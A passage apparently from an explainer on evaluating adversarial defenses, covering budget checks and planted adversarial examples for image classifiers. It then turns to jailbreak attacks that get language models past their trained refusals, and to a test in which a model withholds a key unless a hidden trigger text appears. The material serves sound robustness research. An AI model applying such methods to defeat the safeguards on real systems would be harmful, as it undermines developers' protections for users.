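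Another check is to increase the budget. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should eventually fall to chance level or lower. A budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to cause this, because it can turn any picture gray. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, had a published accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget, so the original attack must have been flawed. A better attack reduced accuracy to 5% at a budget of only 0.031.

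Passing the large-budget test is weaker evidence than failing it. The unlimited attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" drew cat-like features, which suggested that the defense's gradients were usable. They were usable for large changes, but at a small scale the loss rose and fell so sharply that ordinary PGD got stuck. Zhang and colleagues saw this by plotting the loss on a two-dimensional slice of the space around a picture. Holding the random noise constant made the surface much smoother, but a remaining dip could still trap the attack.

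Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct test, in which the evaluator plants adversarial examples and checks whether the attack finds them. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Take the trained defended model and replace its final layer with a new one that has two arbitrary labels.
2. Train only the new layer, so that every test input has a nearby point, within the budget, that gets the other label.
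3. Run the original attack on this altered model, without changing its settings.
4. Count the inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Each failure is an error by the attack, because at least one such example exists.

The test needs random search as a baseline. If random perturbations found most of the planted examples, a weak attack could pass too, so the evaluator adjusts the new layer until random search rarely succeeds. An attack that then passes has used information from the model rather than luck.

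The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" found 60% of the planted examples. That was enough to show that the published robustness was unreliable, but the 60% can't be used as a correction factor. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 27.1 points, only about 35% of the 78.0-point drop from the best combined attack, so the planted examples were apparently easier to find than the real ones. Even an attack that found every planted example might fail against the original final layer, or against a component such as CrossMax that comes after it.

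### Language models

Language models can have the same problem. An attack on a language model is usually text that gets it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on defending these models risks repeating the cycle in which promising defenses fail when re-evaluated. Attackers had already broken some apparently strong defenses with simple changes to existing attacks.

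Schwinn and colleagues point out that proprietary models were at first vulnerable to attacks built on open models, but some later versions resisted them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the new versions were more robust or the old attacks no longer fit them. Retraining with a second random seed would help answer this for an image classifier, but only the developer could retrain a large proprietary model, and doing so would be very expensive.

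The usual checks are also harder to apply to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit always succeeds, so a failure means the attack is broken. As of early 2025, automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limit on the text and no defense in place, and people who wrote attacks by hand did better. A failed attack was therefore weak evidence about the defense. Scoring is also less certain, because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer independent re-evaluations than in image classification, because each one takes more computing power and human effort.

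Schwinn and colleagues suggest a test that resembles planted adversarial examples. A developer trains a model to withhold information, such as a key, unless the input contains a particular hidden text. Researchers then measure whether an attack can get the key. They know in advance that a successful input exists, and they don't need a judge to recognize success. Schwinn and colleagues concede that such simplified tests may miss attacks on complete systems, which can include filters on inputs and outputs. Those filters had given strong results by the time they wrote, whereas attempts to detect adversarial pictures had mostly failed.
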